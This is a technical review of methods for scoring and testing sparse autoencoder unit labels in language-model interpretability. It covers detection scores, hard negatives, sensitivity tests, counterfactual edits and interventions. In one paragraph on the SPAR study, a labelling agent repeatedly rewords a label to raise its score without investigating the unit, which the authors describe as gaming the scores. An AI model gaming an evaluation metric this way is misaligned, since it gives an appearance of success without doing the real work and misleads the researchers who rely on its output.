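*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) automates a similar search in image datasets. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtle pictures show a beach and only 15% an underwater scene. ConceptScope sorts things that accompany the turtle, such as the beach, from the turtle itself. It uses an SAE trained on the activations of CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Of the SAE's 32,768 units, 3,103 remained after a filter removed those active too weakly or on too many images. GPT-4o labelled the remaining units from their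 top five images, but ConceptScope doesn't use the labels for this sorting.

For each class, ConceptScope looks at the units that are most active on its images. It masks the part of the image where a unit is active, and separately keeps only that part. Let P be the match between the class name and the whole image, P₋ the match with the part masked, and P₊ the match with only that part left. The alignment score is half the sum of two averages over the images of the class:

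½ × (average of P / P₋ + average of P₊ / P)

For one picture of a freight car, masking the train lowered the match from 0.25 to 0.20 and keeping only the train raised it to 0.27, for a score of about 1.17. Concepts that score well above the class's average count as "target" concepts, which are needed to recognise the class. The rest, such as graffiti or railway tracks, are "context" concepts. A context concept counts as "bias" if its average activation on the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

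Choi and Lim tested this on datasets with known biases. They took the ten test images on which a bias unit was most active and counted how many contained the known attribute. On two datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities, all ten contained it, and two earlier methods did equally well. On NICO++, a harder dataset of animals, plants and landscapes, 73% to 74% of the images contained it, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. ConceptScope also found associations in ImageNet that nobody had annotated, such as necklaces on mannequins.

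These results provide little evidence about a pattern as rare as the digit, because the known biases affected between 75% and 95% of the images in a class. The bias rule also favours common patterns. A unit with a value of 1 on 18% of a class's images averages 0.18, so it ranks below one with a value of 0.3 on 75% of them, which averages 0.225. The rule does not compare a concept's activation across classes. The filter removes units that are active almost everywhere, but a concept that is fairly common in many classes could still count as a bias in each.

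Errors in the units also distort the counts. When Choi and Lim matched units to annotated attributes, average precision was 0.73 and average recall was 0.74. If the researcher had to detect sevens with a unit of that quality, she would measure about 16% and 6% instead of 18% and 4%, and would need about 155 passages per group instead of 75. These figures assume that the unit's errors are unrelated to whether a passage is tagged. If they are related, the errors alone could produce a difference.

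### Attributes that nobody lists

A search of 10,000 attributes tests only the attributes on the list. Carlson compares the usual practice of choosing attributes by hand to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. A large dictionary of units covers more attributes, but it also has gaps. If the pattern is a 7 in the last line of a letter, or a 7 together with a first name, a list of single attributes may show only a weak sign of it.

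Ten thousand attributes form about 50 million pairs, but correcting for all of them with Bonferroni raises the sample needed to detect a difference between 18% and 4% to only about 460 passages per group. Thinking of the right attributes is harder, and a larger sample can't make up for leaving one out.

Nor can a larger sample show whether the unit responds to the digit. For that, the researcher has to edit the passages.

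## Why an incomplete label can score well

Editing passages takes effort, and nobody does it for every unit in a large dictionary, so most labels get a quicker check. A language model, called the scorer, uses the label to predict when the unit will be active, and the label's score reflects how accurate the predictions are. A label that omits the digit can still get an almost perfect score.

### What the scorer sees

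Simulation, the oldest of the standard scores, comes from the 2023 work by Bills and colleagues that introduced automated labelling. It takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed several scores that need less, including the other three in this table.

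| Score | Input besides the label | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A passage | How strongly the unit is active on each token | Correlation between predicted and true activations |
| Detection | A passage | Whether the unit is active anywhere in it | Share of correct answers |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens activate the unit | Share of correct answers |
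| Embedding | A passage | How similar the passage is to the label | How often an active passage is more similar than an inactive one |

For the embedding score, the scorer is a small model that compares embeddings of the label and the passage.

Fuzzing, detection and simulation scores measure different things. Suppose a unit is active on the word "sorry", but only in letters. The label "the word 'sorry'" would score well on fuzzing because it identifies the right word, but worse on detection if the test included novels in which someone says sorry. Simulation tests usually combine the strongest examples with random text, so a pattern that occurs only among weaker examples hardly affects the score.

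A label's recall is the share of tagged passages that fit it, and its precision is the share of passages fitting it that are tagged. "Apologies" has perfect recall if every tagged passage contains an apology, but low precision if most apologies leave the unit inactive. When a detection test contains equal numbers of tagged and inactive passages, the share of correct answers equals the balanced accuracy:

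½ × (share of tagged passages that fit the label + share of inactive passages that don't)

The first share is the recall. The second depends on which negatives the test includes.

### The arithmetic for "apologies"

Suppose the scorer never misreads a passage, and 1% of random inactive passages contain an apology.

| Tagged passages | Negatives | Tagged passages that fit "apologies" | Negatives that fit "apologies" | Balanced accuracy |
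|---|---|---|---|---|
| All contain an apology | Random | 100% | 1% | 99.5% |
| All contain an apology | Half random, half apologies | 100% | 50.5% | 74.75% |
| All contain an apology | All apologies | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 15% contain a 7 and no apology | Random | 85% | 1% | 92% |

In the first row, the label scores 99.5% whether or not the unit has anything to do with sevens. It would get the same score even if few apologies activated the unit. If 100 of 100,000 passages activate the unit, about 999 of the other 99,900 contain an apology, so the label's precision is only 9%. The score stays high because so few of the test's negatives contain an apology. With 50 random negatives, there is about a 60% chance that none contains one.

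The second row has the same unit and label as the first, but the score is 25 points lower because half the negatives are now hard. In the last row, the unit also responds to a second pattern, sevens in passages without an apology. This pattern accounts for 15% of the tagged passages, and the label still scores 92%.

Adding the digit to the label could make the score much worse. In the invented example, a 7 appears in 18% of the tagged apologies and 4% of the others. With random negatives, "apologies that contain a 7" would score about 59%, because 82% of the tagged passages don't contain a 7. It would score higher than plain "apologies" only if more than about 85% of the negatives were apologies, and even if all of them were, the scores would be just 57% and 50%. A more accurate label, such as "apologies, especially those with a 7", wouldn't improve the score with random negatives, because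 the scorer would still do best by answering yes to every apology.

A low score on hard negatives shows that a label is too broad, but doesn't show what the label leaves out. The unit may be inactive on half of all apologies for no reason that anyone could describe. To find out, the researcher has to compare the apologies that activate the unit with those that don't.

### Labels that are too broad

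Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They cite a unit, found by Bills and colleagues, that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every "stop" got a high simulation score. Gao and colleagues explain that this score depends disproportionately on recall, and that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the scorer would be extremely expensive. They instead used short word patterns as labels, which a program can check against text without a language model. They also observed that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their units become more specific.

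Choosing the negatives more carefully is a less demanding way to test precision. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select inactive sentences that closely resemble the tagged ones. They report that these are more effective for showing that a label is wrong, and that they expose biases in existing labelling methods. Similar images made poor negatives for the explainers that Meissen and colleagues tested, but this matters less in scoring, where the label already exists and the negatives only need to fit it.

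Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores instead of one. For clarity, a language model writes passages that fit the label, and these should activate the unit more strongly than random text does. For responsiveness, a language model rates real passages, and those that clearly express the label's concept should activate the unit more strongly than those that don't. Both scores equal

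|2q − 1|

where q is the chance that a passage with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a passage without it. The score is 0 if the two kinds of passage are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate perfectly.

Purity uses the same rated passages, ordered from the strongest activation to the weakest. At each passage, the precision so far is multiplied by the increase in recall, and purity is the sum of these products. It is low if passages without the concept appear near the top of the list. The fourth score, faithfulness, measures how much changing the unit's value makes the concept appear in the model's output.

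One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, presumably because the real passages that activated the unit strongly mentioned a belt. Clarity was low because passages written to fit "belt" didn't activate the unit strongly. Purity could likewise be high for "apologies" if the strongest activations all came from apologies, with or without a 7.

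Puri and colleagues compared these scores with simulation scores on labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An earlier project had trained the explainer on labels with high simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity. The tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and worse purity. So choosing the labels with the best simulation scores didn't pick out the neurons that respond to one thing.

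Larger dictionaries also had worse labels on average. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, clarity fell from 0.57 with about 16,000 units to 0.46 with about 65,000, and purity fell from 0.69 to 0.66. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes them harder for an explainer to describe precisely.

They also point out a bias that could hide an unlabelled pattern. If a unit responds to a concept only in English, a language model may name the concept but leave out the language, though it might mention the language if the text were in Finnish, for example. A scorer with the same bias would not detect this omission when tested on English passages.

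### Expert labels that scored badly

If broad labels score well, more careful ones may score badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne looked into this in a 2026 study for SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research. They began with the first 50 units of a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B and labels from Delphi, a widely used labelling library from the research group EleutherAI. They wanted each label to cover most of the unit's activations, use at most two short sentences, stay accurate on weak and borderline examples, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

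Nineteen of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the unit's inputs when its effect on the output would have explained it better. Three were unclear or too long, and two were false. One false label was "short substrings", given to a unit that is active on tokens ending in "u". The explainer missed the spelling pattern, and it might miss a digit in the same way.

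Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model that could look up examples, write test sentences and change the unit's value before settling on a label. They also asked interpretability researchers to write labels by hand with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the automatic labels and acted as the scorer. These are the average scores on 27 units:

| Score | Expert labels | Agent's labels | Delphi's labels |
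|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Units on which these labels scored best | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the expert labels were better and that the qualifications in them confused the scorer. One unit supports this strongly. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert label scored 59% and described "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and "to" in "to date". Every passage that fits the short label also fits the longer one, so a careful reader using the longer label should find at least as many of the active passages. If half the test passages were inactive, that reader could score 59% only by wrongly flagging about four-fifths of the inactive ones. Ordinary text doesn't contain "thus far"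 or "to date" nearly that often, so the scorer probably misapplied the label.

The embedding scores also partly support this view. The experts did almost as well as Delphi when a model only had to compare the label with the passages, but did badly when Haiku had to apply the label as a rule. However, embedding scores are too coarse to show whether a label's boundaries are in the right place.

The experts' labels scored worse in other cases. They described one unit as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Manual tests seemed to support this label, but it scored 30.5% on detection, well below guessing. A person might also struggle to apply such a vague rule. An expert described another unit as anticipating a next token related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The expert may have been right about what the unit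 does, but detection only tests whether a label predicts when the unit is active.

Nobody outside the project judged whether the expert labels were more accurate, and the comparison covered only 27 units from one layer of a small model. The "so far" result is hard to blame on the expert, but it doesn't show that the other expert labels were good. Scoring the same labels again with a stronger model would help to settle this, because a sharp rise in the experts' scores would mean the problem was mostly Haiku.

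The scores also affected how the agent wrote its labels. In one run, it tried 45 rewordings of a label and gained 2 percentage points, without investigating the unit any further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried moved towards gaming the scores instead of explaining the units better.

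### One label for many units

A label can describe a unit correctly and still fail to distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 units from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the units shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 units. Identifying one unit among 722 takes about 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provided 6.65 bits on average. The remaining uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely units.

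The researchers sometimes noticed patterns that a label left out. They noted that some "plural nouns" units are active in algebra or in scientific contexts. Another is active mainly in certain positions in a sentence, and for this one they wrote "not sure if spurious". Someone who sees only the labels would not learn of these patterns.

Ordinary detection scores don't reveal that a label is incomplete. Suppose one unit is active on apologies that contain a 7, another is active on apologies that don't, and both are labelled "apologies". With random negatives, both labels score about 99.5%. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares each unit with the units whose active passages overlap most with its own. The scorer gets two passages, one that activates only the first unit and one that activates only the other, and decides which fits the first unit's label better. For these two units,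 a scorer given the label "apologies" would do no better than guessing. McCann describes the procedure but doesn't test it on real labels.

The 82.1% figure may overstate the problem. The units come from two models and many layers, and a model might well represent plural nouns in more than one layer. The most common labels nearly all concern grammar, so the collection is probably not typical of a whole dictionary. McCann expects automated labels to overlap even more, but didn't measure this. Exact matches might be rarer, though, because automated labels can be much longer. One of Delphi's labels in the SPAR study was 89 words long.

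### Labels for partly random units

If a high score showed that a unit represents something the SAE learned from the model, random units should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 units from each SAE using up to 15 of the strongest examples. It then predicted, from the label alone, which of 100 passages, half tagged and half random negatives, would activate the unit.

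Labels for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 on average, while labels for a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88. However, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder was free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder directions at random values, only about 30% of the units scored above 0.7. The score therefore distinguishes trained units from much more random ones, but it barely changed under the milder restriction.

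Even some random encoder directions received good labels. Like the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tried in BERT, these may pick out groups of similar passages, and a label for such a group will score well against random text.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reports that two of the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, fail several reliability checks at their usual settings. The other measures vary more between repeated runs and are worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

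### The case for a cheap filter

Standard scores are still useful for finding labels that are badly wrong. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their method can label a million units for $200, and they accept some bad labels because cheap scores can help remove them. The agent in the SPAR study cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per unit, so a million units would cost at least $390,000. Nobody will investigate every unit at that price, so it makes sense to run a cheap test first.

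*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) provides some evidence that such a test can detect poor units. In many language models, a few extremely large values cause most of the variation in activations to lie along one direction. Each newly trained SAE may rebuild this direction from a different set of units. These units look important because zeroing one can make the model's predictions much worse, but most don't recur in another run.

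For Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan had one language model label the 100 most important units and another score the labels against random inactive passages. The labels scored 0.551, where 0.5 is chance. The score rose to 0.732 when they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, so the low score had reflected a real problem with the units. Scores also rose on several other models but fell on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

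Scores also depended on which language model explained the units and which one scored the explanations. When the two models swapped roles, the score for the original Pythia units was 0.669 instead of 0.551. A threshold chosen for one pair of models may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another. Passing is also weak evidence by itself, because Kim and colleagues found that score thresholds accepted most of their noisy units. Anyone relying on a label should first test it again with hard negatives.

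### Judging units without labels

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the unit has no coherent pattern to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these possibilities by testing the unit without a label. They ask a person or a language model to find the intruder among five passages. Four of the passages activate the unit about equally strongly, while the intruder activates other units but not this one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

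Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 units from SAEs for SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest activations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the units in much the same order (correlation 0.85). Another version takes less compute and uses an embedding model to measure how similar the active passages are. Its scores matched the human scores much less closely (correlation 0.48).

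If people can find the intruder easily but the unit's label scores badly, the problem is probably the label or the scorer. The intruder test would have been a useful check on the disputed units in the SPAR study. It also works for units whose pattern people can recognise but can't easily describe.

However, the result depends on the choice of intruder, just as a detection score depends on the negatives. A recipe is easy to spot among four apologies, whether or not any of the apologies contains a 7. A fairer test of the digit's role would use an apology that doesn't activate the unit as the intruder. If sevens were the only clue, the best strategy would be to pick a passage without a 7, which would find the intruder about 23% of the time.

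## Testing a label with newly written or edited inputs

Detection and intruder tests mostly use passages from an existing corpus. If two attributes always occur together in that corpus, no test on it can show which of them activates a unit. Suppose every apology contained a 7 and no other passage did. A unit that detects apologies, one that detects sevens and one that activates only when both are present would be active on the same passages. The labels "apologies" and "text containing a 7" would get the same score, however many passages the researcher collected.

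Most correlations are weaker than that, but apologies that contain a 7 may still differ from other apologies in ways nobody has listed. Changing "order 4471" to "order 4431" in one apology letter avoids this, because the resulting counterfactual pair differs only in that digit.

### Two attributes, four versions

The basic design uses four versions of each passage: one with both an apology and a digit, one with only the apology, one with only the digit, and one with neither. The invented activations in this table show how three units might respond.

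| Version | Ignores the digit | Digit adds to it | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry that order 4471 arrived late" | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| "We are sorry that order 4431 arrived late" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| "We can confirm that order 4471 arrived late" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "We can confirm that order 4431 arrived late" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher calculates the digit's effect by subtracting a unit's activation on the 4431 version from its activation on the 4471 version, once with the apology and once without it. The two effects are 0 and 0 for the unit that ignores the digit, 1 and 1 for the unit whose activation the digit raises by a fixed amount, and 4 and 0 for the unit that needs both the digit and the apology. The interaction is the first effect minus the second, so it is zero unless the digit's effect depends on the apology. A unit that responds only to sevens would also have an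 interaction of zero, but its effects would be 4 and 4, and the apology would not change its activation.

A single unit can produce more than one of these patterns because the SAE sets low values to zero. Suppose that a clear apology adds 5 to the unit's value, a passing apology adds 1.5 and a 7 adds 1, and that the SAE then subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero. Clear apologies get 3 without a 7 and 4 with one, so the digit seems to add a little. Passing apologies get 0 without a 7 and 0.5 with one, so the unit seems to need both. A 7 without an apology gets 0. The researcher should therefore include weak apologies in the test and also look at the values before the SAE sets low ones to zero, where the digit adds 1 in every case.

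She can also use the earlier counts to make a prediction. If half of all apologies activate the unit, then 82% of apologies with a 7 activate it, compared with 46% of the rest. If the digit explains that whole gap and never makes the unit less active, changing the sevens in the 180 tagged passages that contain one should deactivate the unit in about 79 of them. If the unit responds only to the kind of letter, the edits should deactivate it in none. Editing twenty of these passages would usually be enough to distinguish the two explanations, since she'd expect about nine deactivations under the first and none under the second.

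She should also make a control edit, such as changing a 4 to a 5 in the same letters. If that deactivates the unit as often as changing the 7 does, the unit's response isn't specific to the 7. The apology is harder to edit than the digit, because replacing it with "we can confirm that" also changes the tone. She should therefore try several rewordings.

### Cue words in text without reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested units that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such units by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. But reasoning tends to come with certain cue words, and a unit might respond to those instead. To check this, the team inserted the cue words into text without reasoning and looked at whether the unit became active. They also used a language model to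 search for counterexamples to the claim that the unit represents reasoning.

The conference version of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that SAEs can favour simple correlates of reasoning in the settings it covers. Its theoretical analysis suggests that this happens because reasoning varies greatly from case to case while a cue stays much the same, and a penalty on activity can favour keeping the stable cue. Labels for apologies might have the same problem, since people apologise in many ways but the number 7 does not vary.

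### New text modelled on the tagged examples

Unlike the four-version test, sensitivity testing doesn't require a suspected spurious feature, because it only measures how often a unit is active on new text of the kind that should activate it. A language model can write such text from the label, but if the unit then stays inactive, the problem could be with either the label or the unit.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving the label out. For each unit, they collect 15 short snippets that activate it: the ten that activate it most strongly, and five sampled with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They give these to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new snippets like them. The unit's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the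 new snippets less likely to activate the unit, apparently because some labels were too general. This is evidence that the examples contained information missing from the labels.

They applied the test to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about a million units. Most units did well, but sensitivity correlated only weakly with label score (0.24). Of the 1,347 units whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Eight had a sensitivity of zero, meaning that none of their new snippets activated them. For three of those eight, the cause may be the generator, because its snippets began immediately with the words meant to activate the unit and gave the model no context.

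To check whether the new text was similar to the examples that had activated a unit, annotators compared those examples with 62 new snippets that had not. They rated 79% of these snippets "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for snippets that did activate the unit. These units evidently depend on something that readers of the examples don't notice. In some cases the cause may be absorption, where a more specific unit is active instead.

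Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The true figures could well be lower, because Tian and colleagues tested only units that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of their own shortened examples. This excluded 51% of units in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. It would probably have excluded a unit that is active on "sorry" only when a company's letterhead appears fifty words earlier.

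For the apology unit, this test would show that the label is missing something but would give little indication that the missing element is the digit 7. If the new apologies contained sevens as often as the tagged ones, and otherwise resembled apologies in the corpus, about 52% would activate the unit. If the generator left out sevens, 46% would.

### Labels judged by the text they produce

Writing texts from a label is still the right way to test it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the results to train a better explainer. Like the model that Meng and colleagues trained, this explainer writes a label from a unit's direction and first learns to imitate existing labels. Those labels come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units. For each of several thousand further units, the explainer then writes six candidate labels, and another model writes four texts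 from each. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its four texts produces. Training teaches the explainer to prefer the best candidate over one that sounds plausible but scores lower. After a second round of this, the researchers test the explainer on units it has never seen.

In two of their cases, text written from a plausible label produced no activation. The first label, for a unit in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, was about coding syntax and web development, and its text was about a button on a web page. SAEExplainer's label for the same unit named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and its text produced an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 recorded on Neuronpedia. The second label, written by GPT-5 for a unit in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, was third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". SAEExplainer's label for that unit was film titles that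 include the word "Hates", and a list of invented films such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* produced an activation of 12.4, against a recorded maximum of about 3.

The old labels clearly fail here, but the new ones may not be right. The list of films contains both the word "Hates" and film titles, which is only one of the four possible combinations of having or lacking each. The unit might respond to the capitalised word wherever it appears. To find out whether the titles matter, someone would have to try "Hates" in another setting and film titles without "Hates". The researchers also picked these cases to illustrate the method, and they show only one text for each label.

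Generative accuracy is the share of ten new texts, written from the label, that raise the unit's activation above half its recorded maximum.

| Source of the labels | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 33.9% | 21.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 18.6% |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4% | 46.1% | 26.6% |

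Most texts written from the default labels did not reach half the maximum activation. That threshold is demanding, and a label that accurately covers weak activations could still do badly on it. A stronger explainer helped far more on some layers than on others.

Rewarding high activations also makes labels narrower. When He and colleagues let the explainer choose from ten candidates per unit instead of two, generative accuracy rose, but the labels described the unit's effect on the model's output less well. They conclude that labels chosen for maximum activation lose some of the unit's broader meaning. If a 7 raises the apology unit's activation, this procedure might well discover that, but it could select the label "apologies that contain a 7", which leaves out most of the tagged apologies.

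### One language in two alphabets

A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't mention a language or an alphabet, so a reader will expect the unit to work in all of them. Testing this is difficult because a translation changes the words along with the language. Serbian avoids part of this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without losing anything. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change the alphabet while keeping the words and meaning the same.

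Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a paraphrase of each. He first measured how much the active SAE units overlapped between two versions of a sentence, dividing the number of units active on both by the number active on either.

| What changes between the two versions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
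| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 |
| The same three, and meaning as well | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet their overlap was three times that of unrelated sentences. Many of these units therefore seem to respond to meaning.

Karne then chose units that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a topic. He counted how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

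| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the units failed to activate on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on English paraphrases. They also failed on Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin letters. For example, the "Olympic athletes" unit was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The units' activity therefore depends partly on the alphabet, which is not part of their labels.

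The comparison between alphabets is the strongest part of this evidence. The fourfold gap is less certain because Karne selected units that were already active on the English and Russian versions of the sentence, which favours those languages. He treats the gap as an upper bound. He also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a unit that was active on the word "skier" but inactive by the last token would count as a miss. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it shouldn't obviously favour one alphabet.

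The labels omit where the units are less reliable. Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite wrote separate sets of labels, and the gap between alphabets was almost the same for both, at 1.35 and 1.36. Including units whose labels described something other than a topic made no clear difference. The misses therefore come from the units, and the label "Olympic athletes, less reliably in Serbian" would describe the behaviour correctly. Karne suggests that units work best on the kinds of text that the model saw most in training. Russian makes up roughly 6–7% of the pages in a large web archive and Serbian less than 0.3%, with more Serbian in Latin letters than in Cyrillic. These shares fit the order of the results, but he didn't test the explanation. He recommends choosing the explainer's examples from several languages.

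### Revising a label after it fails

A failed prediction can also show how to improve the label. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) tried this with its neuron labels. According to OpenAI's summary, which AI Singapore (2024) republished, GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to a label, and the researchers ran them through the network and revised the label based on the activations. Scores rose, though the vast majority of labels still scored poorly. The better labels needed revision too, since those that did badly in the audit by Huang and colleagues belonged to neurons in the best-scoring 0.6%.

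Ma and colleagues adapted the idea to SAE units in their 2025 work on close negatives. They argue that existing labels are often too broad and don't account for units that respond to several things. Their method builds a label from separate components and refines it repeatedly through a tree of revisions. They report that both changes improve the labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a related method that sorts a neuron's activating text by meaning, then uses the neuron's activations to refine a label for each meaning. Separate components should help with the digit, because an explainer can add "sometimes with a 7" without fitting it into a common theme.

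SAEExplainer measures how much this kind of feedback can help, although it revises the explainer rather than editing each label by hand. On layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first round of feedback raised generative accuracy by 26%, and the second raised it further. For one unit, the first label was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it succeeded. After the first round, the label included shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the texts succeeded. After the second, the label included the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of the texts succeeded.

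These gains come from testing labels against the network, but each revision can use only the counterexamples someone has tried. If the generator never varies the digits, a label can go from "apologies" to "formal apologies" to "apologies to customers" without anyone discovering that the 7 matters. The researcher should test the final label on texts not used in the revisions, since a label can become tailored to the examples used to revise it.

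### Problems with made-up text

Editing can produce text that nobody would write. "Sorry I missed your birthday, 7" contains an apology and a 7, but a unit's response to it may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary apologies. A better test compares "Sorry I missed your 47th birthday" with the same sentence using "43rd". Even careful rewriting can produce awkward text. Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 write or translate the paraphrases, and native speakers accepted 96% of the English ones as natural and faithful but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Their corrections usually changed only one to three words and made no consistent difference to his results. Awkward text is probably more likely when the two attributes seldom occur together, because there may be few natural ways to combine them.

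A generator also introduces patterns of its own. In the sensitivity study, 27.9% of pairs of generated snippets shared a run of two or more tokens, compared with 18.0% of pairs of real examples. If a language model tends to write apologies with numbers as business letters and apologies without numbers as personal notes, its texts will reproduce the correlation that the researcher wants to break. Changing one character in an existing passage is safer than asking for two new passages. Such small edits are harder to make to images, and Meissen and colleagues found that generated image pairs could differ in unintended ways.

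The most serious limit of the four-version test is that it covers only the attributes someone suspects. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes would require 1,024 versions of each passage. Testing attributes one at a time requires far fewer versions, but it misses units that respond only when two attributes occur together.

Sensitivity tests can also suggest further attributes. Tian and colleagues suggest using their generated texts to study the boundary between inputs that do and don't activate a unit. The researcher could generate a few hundred apologies, split them by whether the unit is active, and compare how often each word and character appears in the two groups. Any difference might still be an artifact of the generator, so she should then make the same change in real letters and see whether the unit responds.

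## Finding out whether the model uses the unlabelled pattern

Even if changing a 7 to a 3 lowers the apology unit's activation, the model's output may stay the same. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and Wd = 0 for some direction d, then moving the activations along d doesn't change that layer's result. It is probably more common for later layers to give a direction little weight, or for two of them to respond to it in ways that cancel out.

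The answer also depends on which output is being studied. A model may use the 7 when copying an order number into its reply, but not when classifying the letter's tone. The researcher therefore has to choose an output first. She can then change the unit's value while the model runs, by setting it to zero (ablation), raising it (steering), or giving it the value it has on another passage (patching).

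### One intervention, step by step

Say a model reads an apology letter and then completes the sentence "The tone of this letter is". The researcher wants to know whether the 7 affects the completion through the apology unit.

1. She chooses a measure m of the output, here the log-probability of "formal" minus the log-probability of "casual".
2. She runs the letter with order number 4471, and records m and the unit's activation a at each token.
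3. She changes the number to 4431, runs the letter again, and records m and the new activation a′.
4. She runs the 4471 letter once more, but adds (a′ − a)d to the model's activations at each token, where d is the unit's decoder direction. The later layers then run as usual.
5. She subtracts the m of step 2 from the m of step 4. The difference is the digit's effect through this unit.
6. She repeats this on other letters, and with other units as controls.

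These invented results are for one letter, with the unit's activation at the order number:

| Run | Apology unit's activation | m |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with 4471 | 5.0 | 1.20 |
| Letter with 4431 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| Letter with 4471, apology unit lowered to 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.10 |
| Letter with 4471, control unit lowered by 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.19 |

Changing the digit lowers m by 0.30, and changing only the unit lowers it by 0.10. About a third of the digit's effect therefore seems to pass through this unit, and the rest through other paths.

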